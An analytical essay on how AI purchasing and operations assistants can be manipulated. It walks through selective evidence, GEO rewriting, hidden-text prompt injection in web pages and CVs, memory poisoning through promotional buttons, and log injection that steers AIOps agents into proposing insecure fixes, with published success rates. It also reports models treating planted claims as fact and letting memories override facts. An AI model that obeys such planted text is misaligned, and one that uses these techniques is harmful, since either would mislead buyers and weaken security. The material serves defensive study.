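C does better on both kinds of route, but B has the better total because most of its orders are short. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. B will advertise the bottom row and C the other two, and an assistant that receives only B's figure will wrongly rank B above C for any given delivery. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model costs less over its lifetime, including purchase and fuel. The buyer would want to know which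 other models the salesman could have put on the chart, and what fuel price he assumed.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) proves that such tricks can work even on readers who are not naive. In its main example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor, who wants as many convictions as possible, chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to call. The law requires him to report the full result, and the judge knows exactly how he designed the investigation.

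With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect one, she convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three sevenths of innocent defendants. Out of 100 defendants:

- All 30 guilty ones get a result that points to guilt.
- Of the 70 innocent ones, 30 get the same result.
- The other 40 innocent ones get a result that clears them.

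When a result points to guilt, the chance of guilt is therefore 30/60 = 50%, which is just enough to convict. The judge convicts 60 people out of 100, although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

Bayes' rule doesn't prevent this, because it requires only that the judge's beliefs average out to the starting figure, and they do: 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. The prosecutor gets as many convictions as possible because one result makes the judge just confident enough to convict and the other clears the defendant. The judge makes the right decision in 70 cases (30 convictions and 40 acquittals), the same number as if she had ignored the investigation and acquitted everybody, so only the prosecutor benefits from it.

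The result depends on the prosecutor committing to the design in advance and being unable to hide an outcome he dislikes, whereas B hid ten complaints after reading them. A trade association that designs a certificate for its members is closer to the prosecutor. An assistant might buy from any member that is at least 50% likely to be reliable. If 30% of the members are reliable, a certificate that passes all of the reliable ones and three sevenths of the rest will get 60% of the members approved, even if the association publishes its pass rates. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives the similar example of a pharmaceutical company choosing which animal tests to run first.

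The manufacturer's best protection in this model is a stricter standard. If it insists on a 90% chance that a supplier is reliable, the association can pass only about 3 of every 70 unreliable members before the manufacturer stops accepting its certificate. Total approvals then fall from 60% to 33%. The manufacturer has to keep to the standard, because the association will design its certification around the threshold the manufacturer applies in practice.

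### Order

The order of the evidence often affects an assistant's choice, though it should not. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) measured the size of this effect in three models of that year. They built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four, and told an AI agent to buy one for a typical person. For each of eight product types, from toothpaste to washing machines, they generated 500 versions of the page. They randomly varied the products' positions, labels, prices, ratings and review counts, so a consistent preference for one position could not be due to better products appearing there.

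Claude Sonnet 4 was about 3.4 times as likely to choose a product in the top row as an identical one directly below it. The ratio was 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1 also strongly favoured the first column, while Claude favoured the middle two. When Claude or GPT-4.1 was choosing, a seller could move a product from the bottom row to the top and roughly double its price without losing sales.

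Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. The bias also remained when they received a plain list of product data instead of a web page, so it did not come from how they read images. One update to Gemini switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a seller who learns a model's position bias may not profit from it for long.

Newer systems still have the problem. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, asked ChatGPT, running GPT-6, to rank six versions of a product that differed only in how their pages were written. The version produced by one rewriting method ranked first for 73.8% of brands when the links were in one fixed order, and for 93.8% when the researchers reversed the order.

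Changing the order of documents can have the same effect as omitting some of them. If an assistant reads only the five highest-ranked reviews, someone who can sort B's reviews by "most helpful" can keep complaints out of the top five without deleting them.

### True fragments that suggest a false story

Putting two true statements next to each other can suggest a third that nobody has made. Psychologists who study deception use the term "paltering" for misleading people with truthful statements. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) automated paltering in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*. They took 1,090 rumours from Twitter about six news events, including the 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo. For each rumour, one AI model selected truthful material, a second arranged it into a series of posts, and a third checked the posts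 against the source records. None of the posts presented the rumour as established fact.

The researchers showed the posts to 14 models. Each model first wrote its own account of events without seeing the rumour, and then judged whether the posts supported the rumour. Twelve of the 14 accepted more than 65% of the rumours. In one case, the posts mentioned a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, near the start of the attack and later reported his death. A model concluded that he was the first victim, although the posts did not give the order of the deaths. In another, posts about a siege in a Sydney café included a count of 13 people, and a model took it for the number of hostages.

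The effect depended on arrangement and revision as well as selection. On the Charlie Hebdo rumours, the full procedure succeeded 77.0% of the time, compared with 26.8% when a single model wrote the posts from one prompt. Removing either the arranging or the rounds of revision lowered the rate. Acceptance stayed above 50% even when five copies of a model voted, or when another model reviewed their reports alongside the posts. The copies had all filled the same gap in the same way, so their agreement was no more independent than the reviews that B had copied to other sites.

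These rates count claims that the posts did not establish, but those claims are not necessarily false, since some rumours turn out to be true. The posts also sometimes came close to stating the rumour. For the rumour that the Ottawa shooting suspect had converted to Islam, the draft said that reports had mentioned a conversion. The study is better evidence that models treat a plausible link as a fact than of how often an attacker could lead them to a false conclusion.

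A purchasing assistant could make the same mistake after reading two true sentences about B: "B replaced its logistics director in March" and "On-time deliveries reached 95% in April". If April is always B's quietest month, the new director may not have affected that figure.

### Labels and wording

Allouah and colleagues also tested labels, which they assigned at random so that they were unrelated to product quality. The table shows how each change would affect a product that an agent otherwise chose 10% of the time.

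| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Average rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The agents discounted advertising slightly and relied heavily on the shop's endorsement. Relying on an endorsement is reasonable if the shop gives it for quality, but the agents could not check whether it did. Whoever controls the endorsement therefore has more influence over the agents than most sellers could gain by improving a product.

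Changing only the wording had a smaller and less predictable effect. The researchers asked a second AI model to rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. Over 200 trials before and after each rewrite, the product's average share of purchases rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but the best one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points. A seller who can test many descriptions cheaply would keep the few that raise sales.

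### Does writing for AI answers work?

Marketers call this kind of rewriting generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means writing pages so that AI answers cite or recommend them. The term comes from a paper by Aggarwal and colleagues that first appeared in November 2023. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) reviews 45 studies published since then and explains the origin of the industry's favourite statistic, a gain of "up to 40%".

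Aggarwal and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the top five Google results for each query, rewrote one of them, and measured how much of the answer drew on it, giving extra weight to words near the beginning. Adding quotations raised the rewritten page's share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative increase of about 41%. The model already had the page in its context, so the experiment could not show whether a search engine would find it, nor did it measure clicks or sales. Sellers of GEO services nevertheless often present the result as a promise of a high rank in ChatGPT. When one page gained share, other pages lost it. Adding citations to sources raised a page's share by 115% if it ranked fifth in the Google results, but lowered it by 30% if it ranked first.

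Later tests were less favourable. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested similar methods on more than 1,900 queries about retail products, video games, books, news, debates and general questions. Most methods did nothing useful, and by Martinez's count only three of 54 combinations of method and subject brought a significant improvement. Moving a page higher in the model's context helped much more than rewriting it. The average gain also shrank as more competing pages used the same method.

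Rewriting can even make a page harder to find. Martinez describes SAGEO Arena, a test by Kim and colleagues in which a system had to retrieve pages from a collection of 171,003 documents before answering. Optimising the main text cut the pages' presence in the top 20 results by about 9% and their final citations by 6%. Forgers face the same conflict between the retrieval and generation conditions.

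Kong and colleagues ran the most current test. They invented 80 brands in unusual product categories and published six product pages for each on a real website. All six had the same specifications and almost the same price. One kept its original text, and the other five had descriptions and reviews rewritten by different GEO methods. They gave the links to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and asked for a ranking. If the text made no difference, each page would come first about 17% of the time. Pages rewritten by CORE, a method that repeatedly revises a text in response to its rankings, came first 76.3% of the time on ChatGPT, 67.5% on Grok and 66.3% on Gemini. The runner-up was at least 56 percentage points behind on each.

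This result is much stronger than the earlier ones, but the design favoured CORE. The products were equivalent, so a small difference in wording could decide the ranking. CORE had also received feedback from ChatGPT's rankings before the researchers froze the texts. The researchers also supplied the links, so the assistants did not have to find the pages. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the same texts without web access, it usually put CORE's version last and most often chose the original.

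The rewritten pages were not always truthful either. An automated check compared the numbers in the 400 rewritten descriptions with the specifications and flagged 86 descriptions. These included all 80 written with a method that adds statistics, one of the methods in the 2023 paper. The check did not cover the reviews or claims without numbers, so it may have missed other inventions. A supplier that asks a model to make its true description more persuasive could unintentionally publish a false one.

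There is very little evidence about sales or traffic. Martinez discusses one website where visits from ChatGPT rose by a factor of 5.7 after the owner optimised some pages. But visits to the unchanged pages also rose, by a factor of 3.5, because ChatGPT was growing. The changes accounted for a factor of 1.82 in a statistical model, though a check on dates when nothing had changed showed that chance could plausibly produce an effect of that size. For B, this suggests that rewriting its website is most likely to help when the assistant already has the page and the competing suppliers look about equally good. The rewrite is unlikely to outweigh 12 complaints that the assistant has also read.

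### Reports from inside the organisation

Buyers expect a supplier to promote itself, but they may be less careful with reports from their own colleagues. Suppose the manufacturer's assistant summarises reports from several departments before management decides whether to renew B's contract. The purchasing manager who chose B writes the report on B's first year. He knows more about B than anyone else in the firm, and he will look bad if the contract is not renewed.

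The problem is general because the people who hold the information for a decision often have a personal stake in it. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Bargaining costs, influence costs, and the organization of economic activity*, treat attempts to sway decisions as one of the costs of running an organisation. Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, argues that employees waste valuable time on such attempts whenever managers have discretion over matters that affect employees. He proposes limiting that discretion, especially over decisions that matter a lot to employees but little to the organisation. A firm could therefore allocate parking spaces by seniority, so that nobody would gain by lobbying. It can't as easily use a fixed rule to choose suppliers, because a bad choice is expensive.

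An assistant probably makes this kind of influence easier. An employee can paste a draft into the assistant his director uses, read the summary, and revise the draft until the summary favours him, which he could not do with the director. A director who has worked with him for years may also know to discount his reports because they are always cheerful, but a summary removes the tone and sometimes the author's name. Both effects follow from the incentives, but their size in real firms is unknown.

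A second report that contradicts the first may not help much. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) describes models that receive two conflicting documents, take their answer from one, and present it as ordinary fact. If quality control reports that B's parts keep failing while purchasing reports a successful year, management may read a confident summary of only one report and miss the disagreement it needed to know about.

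### Where persuasion ends and poisoning begins

People who write CVs usually select true information to influence a decision, so a definition of poisoning that covered all such selection would be too broad to be useful. A narrower definition could depend on whether the author stated something false, concealed something relevant, or broke a duty to disclose it. The table applies each test to three documents that contain only true statements.

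| Test | CV tailored to the job | Vendor's brochure | Internal annual report without the bad quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it state anything false? | No | No | No |
| Does it leave out something relevant? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did the author owe the reader the missing facts? | Usually not | Usually not | Yes |

Falsity is the easiest test to apply, but it clears the internal report, which is the one document that nearly everybody would object to. Concealment has the opposite fault, because it condemns all three. (An applicant who adds hidden text addressed to the screening software has planted an instruction, which is a separate problem from selection.)

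Judging omissions by the duty to disclose gives the most sensible results. An employee who reports to an employer on a year must cover all four quarters. A job applicant may leave out a summer job unless the form requires a list of every past employer. B may leave late deliveries out of its brochure, but if the manufacturer's tender requires a full list of them, B breaches its duty by omitting any. The same omission can therefore be acceptable in one document but not in another, which matches how people judge these cases.

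However, this test does not cover strangers, such as an anonymous account that posts true fragments to spread a rumour, or a propaganda network, because they owe their readers no particular disclosure. For them, a narrower version of the concealment test works better, based on whether the author hid that the information had been selected. A brochure openly gives the seller's side, so buyers can apply some of the scepticism that Milgrom described. If B posts its ten chosen reviews under the heading "All customer reviews", buyers lose that defence. Selection is therefore best called poisoning when the author breaks a duty to disclose or passes the selection off as complete or independent, and input shaping otherwise.

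Martinez sets four tests for acceptable GEO. A page must keep its facts and their qualifications true, use genuine evidence, contain no hidden commands, and both disclose its commercial purpose and treat competitors fairly. These tests would catch the invented statistics, but none of them covers what the page leaves out. B's ten reviews would pass all four on a page that clearly belonged to B.

Any boundary based on openness also assumes that the reader can use what is disclosed. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) tested this with agents that choose between software packages using descriptions written by the packages' publishers. The researchers labelled the descriptions with their source, and in another condition added a warning that nobody had verified them. The agents still reasoned from a publisher's claim as if it were an established fact. Rewriting the claim as an attributed quotation did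 not weaken the attack. A brochure that would mislead no human buyer may therefore mislead an assistant, even if the vendor has labelled it honestly. It would be unfair to call that vendor a poisoner, because the responsibility lies more with the firm that lets its assistant treat sales material as evidence.

Whether an omission counts as data poisoning still depends on intention. If the purchasing manager leaves out B's bad quarter because he knows the assistant will summarise his report, he has poisoned the assistant's data. If he didn't know that software would read the report, he has only deceived his director, although the assistant's summary will be just as wrong.

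## Planting instructions in what a system reads or remembers

A supplier that selects its reviews still needs the assistant to read them and reach a favourable conclusion. It can instead place a command in the material itself, which is called an indirect prompt injection. The supplier may use the command to get one favourable answer, or to make the assistant save a note that will affect many later answers.

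### Why a model can mistake data for a command

Programmers largely solved SQL injection by sending the database its command and the visitor's text separately. Language models have no equivalent, because everything in the context reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, from which it computes

P(next token | all the tokens before it)

This expression doesn't record who wrote each token. Developers insert markers to show where a user's message or a document begins, and train models to give some parts more authority than others. But the markers are tokens too, and the model has learned only a tendency to follow them, which other text can outweigh. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a second weakness. Once several sources share a context, a model can't reliably tell which one a statement came from, so it may give a stranger's web page the same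 weight as its user's words.

A model cannot ignore every instruction it finds in a document, because people often want it to follow them. For example, a buyer may ask it to complete a tender form according to the instructions printed on the form. The model has to judge whether the buyer would want a particular instruction followed, and it sometimes judges wrongly.

### From B's web page to the recommendation

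Suppose B adds a command to its product page, in letters the same colour as the background.

1. A buyer asks the assistant whether to use B, and the search component fetches the page.
2. The software extracts the page's text and discards its colours, so the hidden sentence now looks like any other.
3. The text enters the context along with the buyer's question and B's 20 genuine reviews.
4. If the model treats the sentence as a command, it recommends B and probably supports the recommendation with facts from B's page. The buyer sees a normal answer.

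The reviews still give odds of 1:16 that B is reliable, or 6%, so an assistant that follows the evidence would advise against B. If q is the chance that the model obeys the command, then

P(B recommended) = q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q

The result does not depend on the reviews. Ten times as many reviews in the same proportions would lower the odds that B is reliable to about one in a trillion, but the chance of a recommendation would still be q. Four forged reviews were enough to bring the original odds up to even, but they would make no practical difference with this many reviews. The formula is a simplification, because in practice q may fall as complaints accumulate, since a command to praise B looks odder beside 120 complaints.

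A milder command distorts the evidence but leaves it in the calculation. Suppose B's website claims that 95% of its deliveries arrive on time, and that nine in ten suppliers make such a claim whether or not they are reliable, so the claim has a likelihood ratio of 1. If the hidden text leads the assistant to treat B's website as an authority, it may read the claim as a figure that only 4.5% of unreliable suppliers could show. The ratio becomes 0.90 / 0.045 = 20, and the odds rise to 1.25:1, a probability of 56%. That is enough for the assistant to recommend B, and it can explain the recommendation with what looks like ordinary reasoning.

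### The longer route through memory

If a command in a web page gets the assistant to save a note, the effect can outlast the page. *Hidden in Memory* divides such an attack into three stages:

P(success) = P(note stored) × P(note recalled | stored) × P(note used | recalled)

Dash and colleagues describe four ways that planted text can enter an agent's memory. The agent may obey a direct command to remember it. It may have standing instructions to save anything relevant, and judge that the planted text qualifies. It may run out of room in its context and summarise the conversation so far, including the planted text. Finally, some agents turn a completed task into a reusable procedure, which can preserve a step that an outsider added.

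When a system stores a statement, it tends to lose the evidence of where the statement came from. According to Dash and colleagues, current systems have no robust way to track the origin of what they store. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that memory software can rewrite a hedged remark as a settled fact, and that the agent then responds to the confident wording rather than the source. For example, "B's website claims that B is the most dependable supplier" could become "B is the most dependable supplier", with no sign that B wrote it.

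Memory also makes the harm uneven across buyers. Suppose an assistant has a 30% chance of storing B's note, and a stored note distorts the answers to half of a buyer's later questions about suppliers. If each buyer asks 40 such questions in a year, the average is six distorted answers per buyer, but about seven buyers in ten will get none and the other three will get about 20 each. A firm that tests one or two buyers' assistants could easily pick clean ones and conclude that there is no problem.

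### The "Summarize with AI" buttons

The best-documented commercial attempts to do this are the promotional buttons that Microsoft reported in February 2026. Clicking one opened the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page, and also to remember the company as a trusted source or cite it in future conversations.

The assistant receives this command where the user normally types, not in a document, so even a model that perfectly separated its user's requests from outside material would mistake it for the user's own request. The visitor could have read the prompt by hovering over the button, but few people inspect a link that offers a summary.

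Microsoft's researchers found the prompts by reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They identified 50 distinct prompts ("over 50" in the post's summary) from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. The count probably misses many buttons whose links nobody emailed.

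The researchers traced the trend to free tools. Microsoft named two: CiteMET, a ready-made package of code for adding such buttons to a site, and AI Share URL Creator, which generates the links without any programming. Their makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory". This marketing suggests that many of the companies saw the buttons as search optimisation rather than an attack. It also explains how similar prompts appeared in unrelated industries.

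Microsoft did not measure whether any recommendation changed, and it gives no figures for how many people clicked or how many assistants stored the note. It demonstrates the method on an invented website, which then appears in an assistant's list of saved memories as a trusted source. It also describes a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider on a poisoned assistant's advice, but says the story is hypothetical. The 50 prompts are therefore good evidence that companies have tried this, but they don't show how well it works. Microsoft notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time.

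Microsoft says it has added protections to Copilot and is still adding them. It lists filters for known injection patterns, separation of the user's instructions from outside content, continuous monitoring, and a settings page where users can view and delete saved memories. In "multiple cases" it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. It does not say how many cases or which protection was responsible.

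Later warnings have mostly been about what an attacker could do. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* covered a threat model from the security company Forcepoint, in which hidden text on a web page becomes a "fact" that an agent trusts in unrelated tasks weeks later. Forcepoint was describing a possible attack, not a second campaign like the one with the buttons.

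### What a remembered preference does to an answer

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) reports an October 2026 experiment that comes close to the measurement Microsoft did not make. Hagar asked six current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, five questions about the US midterm elections. For each question, every model received the same ten search results. Only a short note in memory varied, such as one recording that the user liked to read a certain publisher. Each combination ran ten times, for 3,000 trials in total.

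A memory note naming a publisher raised the chance that the publisher appeared among the first three cited sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. When the note named a right-leaning publisher, GPT-6 Astra put that publisher in its first three citations 78% of the time, compared with 24% without the note. A note that the user kept a houseplant had no detectable effect, so the effect depended on the note's content. The Claude models already cited most of the ten sources, so the note mainly moved the named publisher up their lists. The GPT models cited about three, so the note often determined whether the publisher appeared at all.

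Another note recorded that the user distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. With that note, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing misinformation or a conspiracy theory in 54% of its answers, up from 24%. The three OpenAI models did not cite such an article under any condition. Citing an article puts it in front of the reader, even if the citation is not an endorsement.

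Hagar wrote the notes into memory directly, so the experiment does not show how easily an outsider could plant one. The note "The user likes to read this publisher" is also weaker and more natural than a request to treat a company as an authority. Still, the results make it likely that assistants that stored the promotional notes would at least cite the company's pages more often.

Even if the assistant cites B's page, it may still advise against B. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether memories can override facts. It placed a user's mistaken belief, phrased as a natural memory, before factual questions and compared the answers with those to the questions alone. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 56.1% to 40.2%, and the share of answers that matched the mistaken belief rose from 24.3% to 52.3%. These tests involved no attack, but the model gave too much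 weight to its user's history, and a planted note would exploit the same weakness.

One task that Xiang and colleagues designed resembles the supplier decision. The user has a favourite laptop, but another model has better specifications, and the assistant should recommend the better one. Such cases are difficult because an assistant should also respect its user's preferences. If a buyer really prefers B, perhaps because B's staff speak the buyer's language, the assistant should take that into account, but a planted preference looks the same to it as a real one.

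### How often attacks on memory succeed

Published success rates depend heavily on the access that each experiment gives the attacker. *MEMORY Wins All* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares the main methods by the access they require. Some attacks write directly to the memory store, which for a personal assistant means that the attacker has already broken into the user's computer and has little need of poisoning. Others ask the agent carefully worded questions, which requires several users to share the agent's memory. The most realistic method for an outsider like B is to put the command in a web page or document and wait for someone to show it to an assistant.

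**Questions to a shared agent.** The best-known attack of this kind, MINJA, reportedly got its false records stored more than 95% of the time and changed the agent's answers more than 70% of the time. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), Sunil, Sinha and colleagues repeated the attack on a hospital records assistant under conditions less favourable to the attacker. The attacker was an ordinary user who tried to make the assistant return one patient's data when a colleague asked about another patient. With an empty memory, the attack worked 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on a small Llama model. After the researchers added six genuine records to the memory, two of them about the patient in question, the rates fell to about 7% and zero.

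The drop on GPT-4o-mini came largely from how the assistant searched its memory. It retrieved the three past queries whose spelling was closest to the new one. The colleague's question and the genuine queries contained only the patient's own number, so the poisoned queries, which also contained the second patient's number, matched less well. An attacker might do better against an assistant that searches by meaning. The test also used only one pair of patients, and its models are now old.

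Genuine memories are therefore not reliable protection. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) tested agents that had no active defence and whose memories already held a five-day working week of ordinary material. The agents stored the malicious text 98% of the time on average and, when they recalled it, acted on it about 60% of the time. Storage rates were lower in two memory systems that rewrite text before saving it, because the rewriting sometimes damaged the command.

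**Documents that a user shows to an assistant.** *Hidden in Memory* tested the use of such documents to plant false memories in six models from early 2026. It used 700 pairings of a document and a false memory, and the documents included news articles, legal filings and computer code. One AI model drafted the wording of the attack and a second criticised the failures, and they repeated this until they had a template that worked with many documents. The attacker could not see the assistant's memory and took no part in the later conversation. The table covers false memories meant to change how an assistant talks or what it recommends, in systems where the model decides what to store.

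| Model | Stored the false memory | Recalled it for a related question | Used it once recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 94% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 91% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 90% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 91% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 95% | 85% |

Across all three stages, the attack succeeded between 41% and 74% of the time, depending on the model. The storage rate alone is a poor measure of the danger, because GPT-5.5 stored nearly every false memory but used only about half of those it recalled, while Claude stored far fewer but used a larger share of those it recalled. Commercial manipulation was among the easiest goals to plant, which is a concern for purchasing. Memories meant to make an agent perform an action, such as uploading files to a given address, had success rates from 3% to 66%, and Claude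 stored only 6.5% of them.

In the same study, the whole attack succeeded at most 1% of the time for conversation and 5% for actions when the later question was unrelated to the false memory. Some assistants, including ChatGPT, put every saved memory into the context, so recall is certain, but models still seldom use an irrelevant memory. A note about B would therefore distort answers to the buyer's questions about suppliers and leave nearly everything else unaffected, contrary to what Forcepoint's scenario might suggest.

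The researchers also tried 25 attacks on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 worked on each. They chose attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the result shows that laboratory successes carry over to real products, but not how often a new attack would work.

Much of the variation comes from the software around the model. Dash and colleagues ran the same open model, GPT-OSS-120B, inside two popular agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, on 3,240 test cases. "Used later" is the share of stored entries that affected a related conversation afterwards.

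| How the text gets into memory | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: used later | Hermes: stored | Hermes: used later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| Command that takes effect when the user agrees to something | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| Repetition, so that a summary keeps it | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| False fact without a command | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
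| Invented record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| Task that the agent saves as a procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58% | 62% |

Averaged across methods with equal weight, attacks got through both stages about 43% of the time on Hermes and 5% on OpenClaw. Hermes saves material more readily and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw uses its memory only when the agent decides to search it. The features that make Hermes easier to poison are also meant to make it more useful on long tasks, so its developers cannot remove the risk without giving up some of that usefulness. *MemoryDojo* (2026) likewise found that a single poisoned observation could influence later sessions, and that the effect differed substantially between memory systems.

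These rates could be different with a stronger model. In the email, Slack and web browsing tests, the researchers also pasted the poisoned text beside the user's request and labelled it untrusted, whereas a real agent would have fetched the text itself. The label still did not prevent the attacks, which is consistent with the earlier finding that agents treat a publisher's claims as fact even when they are marked as unverified.

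### Hidden text in CVs and manuscripts

B has to hope that an assistant fetches its page. A job applicant has a more direct route, because they write the document that the software will judge. They can hide a command in tiny or background-coloured letters, so that a recruiter sees an ordinary CV but the model also receives the command. Researchers can do the same to a referee who asks an AI system to write the review. Hidden prompts of this kind turned up in research manuscripts in July 2025.

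How well a copied command works probably depends on which model reads it. *Hidden in Memory* tested a simpler version of its refined attack, placing the false memory in an invented user review at the end of a document. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored the memory in fewer than 5% of cases, while Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek stored it in 62% to 79%. The experiment measured saved memories rather than scores or reviews, so it is only a rough guide to hiring.

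The two ends of that range would give an applicant very different prospects. Suppose software passes the best 20 of 200 CVs to a recruiter, and an average applicant adds a command that the model obeys with probability q. The applicant's chance of reaching the recruiter is then

P(passed on) = q + (1 − q) × 0.10

If q, the chance that the command works, is 4%, an applicant's chance of reaching the recruiter rises only from 10% to about 14%, a small gain for the risk of being rejected as a cheat. If q is 62%, it rises to about 66%. There are still only 20 places, so every applicant who gets in this way displaces an honest one. If 20 or more applicants used a command that always worked, no honest applicant would reach the recruiter.

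A hidden command in a manuscript should usually matter less. It has no effect on a referee who reads the paper personally, and an editor who receives three reviews can compare a suspiciously favourable one with the other two. This comparison offers no protection if all three referees use similar software, because their reviews are then no longer independent.

Conference organisers could also use this method to catch careless referees. If they hide a command in the PDF asking for an unusual phrase, any review that contains the phrase was probably written by a machine. An author accused of planting a command might claim the same purpose, but the wording usually shows whether the claim is true, since a trap needs only a harmless phrase, not a request for praise.

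## Falsifying the measurements behind automated decisions

A hidden command works only on software that reads text. Many automated decisions depend instead on data that hardly anyone reads, such as server logs, sensor values, prices, star ratings and staff performance figures. Each of these is a claim about an event, and someone may have had a motive and an opportunity to change it. People still tend to accept them as facts because a machine recorded them.

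### From the event to the action

Suppose the manufacturer sends its orders through B's online system, and the contract renews automatically if the system was available for at least 99.9% of the month. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, and B's system was down for 90 of them:

true uptime = 1 − 90 / 43,200 = 99.79%

B should lose the contract. But if the monitor misses 60 of the 90 minutes, the software calculates

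reported uptime = 1 − 30 / 43,200 = 99.93%

and renews it. The threshold allows about 43 minutes of downtime, so hiding 47 minutes would have been enough. That is roughly a thousandth of the month.

The number passes through several links on its way to the decision, and someone can interfere with each of them.

| Link | What normally happens | How someone could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | B's system stops taking orders | B keeps the login page running during the fault, because the monitor checks only that page |
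| Sensor | The monitor sends test requests and notes whether it gets an answer | B answers the monitor's requests from a separate machine |
| Record | The monitor writes each result to a log | An employee relabels an outage as planned maintenance, which the contract does not count |
| Model | Software calculates the monthly figure | Someone changes the formula so that it ignores nights |
| Action | The contract renews or ends | Someone reverses the decision after the software has made it |

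Only the first three rows involve poisoned data, since the last two alter the program or its output. B can interfere with the event and the sensor from its own premises, but changing the log requires a break-in or a helper inside the manufacturer. A missed outage has the same effect as a complaint that never reaches the database.

A monitor is easier to deceive when its checks are predictable. If it checks every five minutes, it detects a random two-minute outage only 40% of the time, but over many outages its uptime percentage is right on average. If B knows the schedule, it can restart its servers between checks, and the monitor will never record an outage. Wikipedia's predictable snapshots have the same weakness.

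### Accurate readings of a staged event

An attacker can falsify a measurement by staging the event being measured, without tampering with any instrument or record. The artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart containing 99 second-hand smartphones through the streets of Berlin. According to the Japan Media Arts Festival's *Google Maps Hacks*, this could turn a clear street from green to red on Google Maps and divert drivers to other routes. Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020) explains that each phone had its own SIM card and was running navigation. The jam did not appear on the map if the cart stopped.

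The phones really were moving slowly along that street. The error was treating each phone as a vehicle held up in traffic. A digital signature on each reading would not have prevented this, because it proves only which device sent the data, not what the device was doing.

### Logs that mislead a repair agent

Some companies use AI agents to diagnose and repair faults in their computer systems, a practice called AIOps (AI for IT operations). The agents rely on telemetry, which consists of logs of individual events, measurements such as error rates, and traces of how requests move between programs. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025), presented as the first security analysis of AIOps, showed that an outsider could steer such an agent without breaking into anything.

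Their attacker knows nothing about the company's internal systems and can use only its public website or app. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker explores the site to find out what kinds of request it accepts.
2. The attacker sends requests that will fail, such as one to follow a user who does not exist. The system logs the error along with whatever the attacker typed as the user's name.
3. Instead of a name, the attacker has typed a plausible but false explanation of the errors, and a "fix" that would weaken the system's security.
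4. The flood of failed requests sets off an alert. The agent starts to investigate, reads the log and adopts the fix.

The researchers tested this on three realistic applications (a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service) with two kinds of agent, each running GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. They tried to make the agents propose three harmful fixes: installing software from a malicious source, going back to a version with a known security hole, and weakening a security setting. In 180 trials, the agent proposed the attacker's fix about 90% of the time. The rate was lowest for the hotel service, at 82%, because its telemetry recorded only web addresses, whose encoding garbled the attacker's text.

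Pasquini and colleagues put ten standard prompt injections into the same logs, in the set-up that had been easiest to attack, and none worked. In about half of these runs, the agent identified the text as malicious. An agent told to find a cause and a remedy has reason to distrust an unrelated command, but a false cause and remedy look like the answer it is searching for. The agents sometimes made the false diagnosis more convincing by adding true details, such as the exact version of the server software. An engineer who has to approve the fix would then see a report that matches the company's own system.

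These success rates are for models from 2024 and 2025, and the attacks succeeded slightly less often against GPT-4.1 than against GPT-4o. The experiments also ran on fault-free systems, so there were no traces of a real fault to suggest a different explanation.

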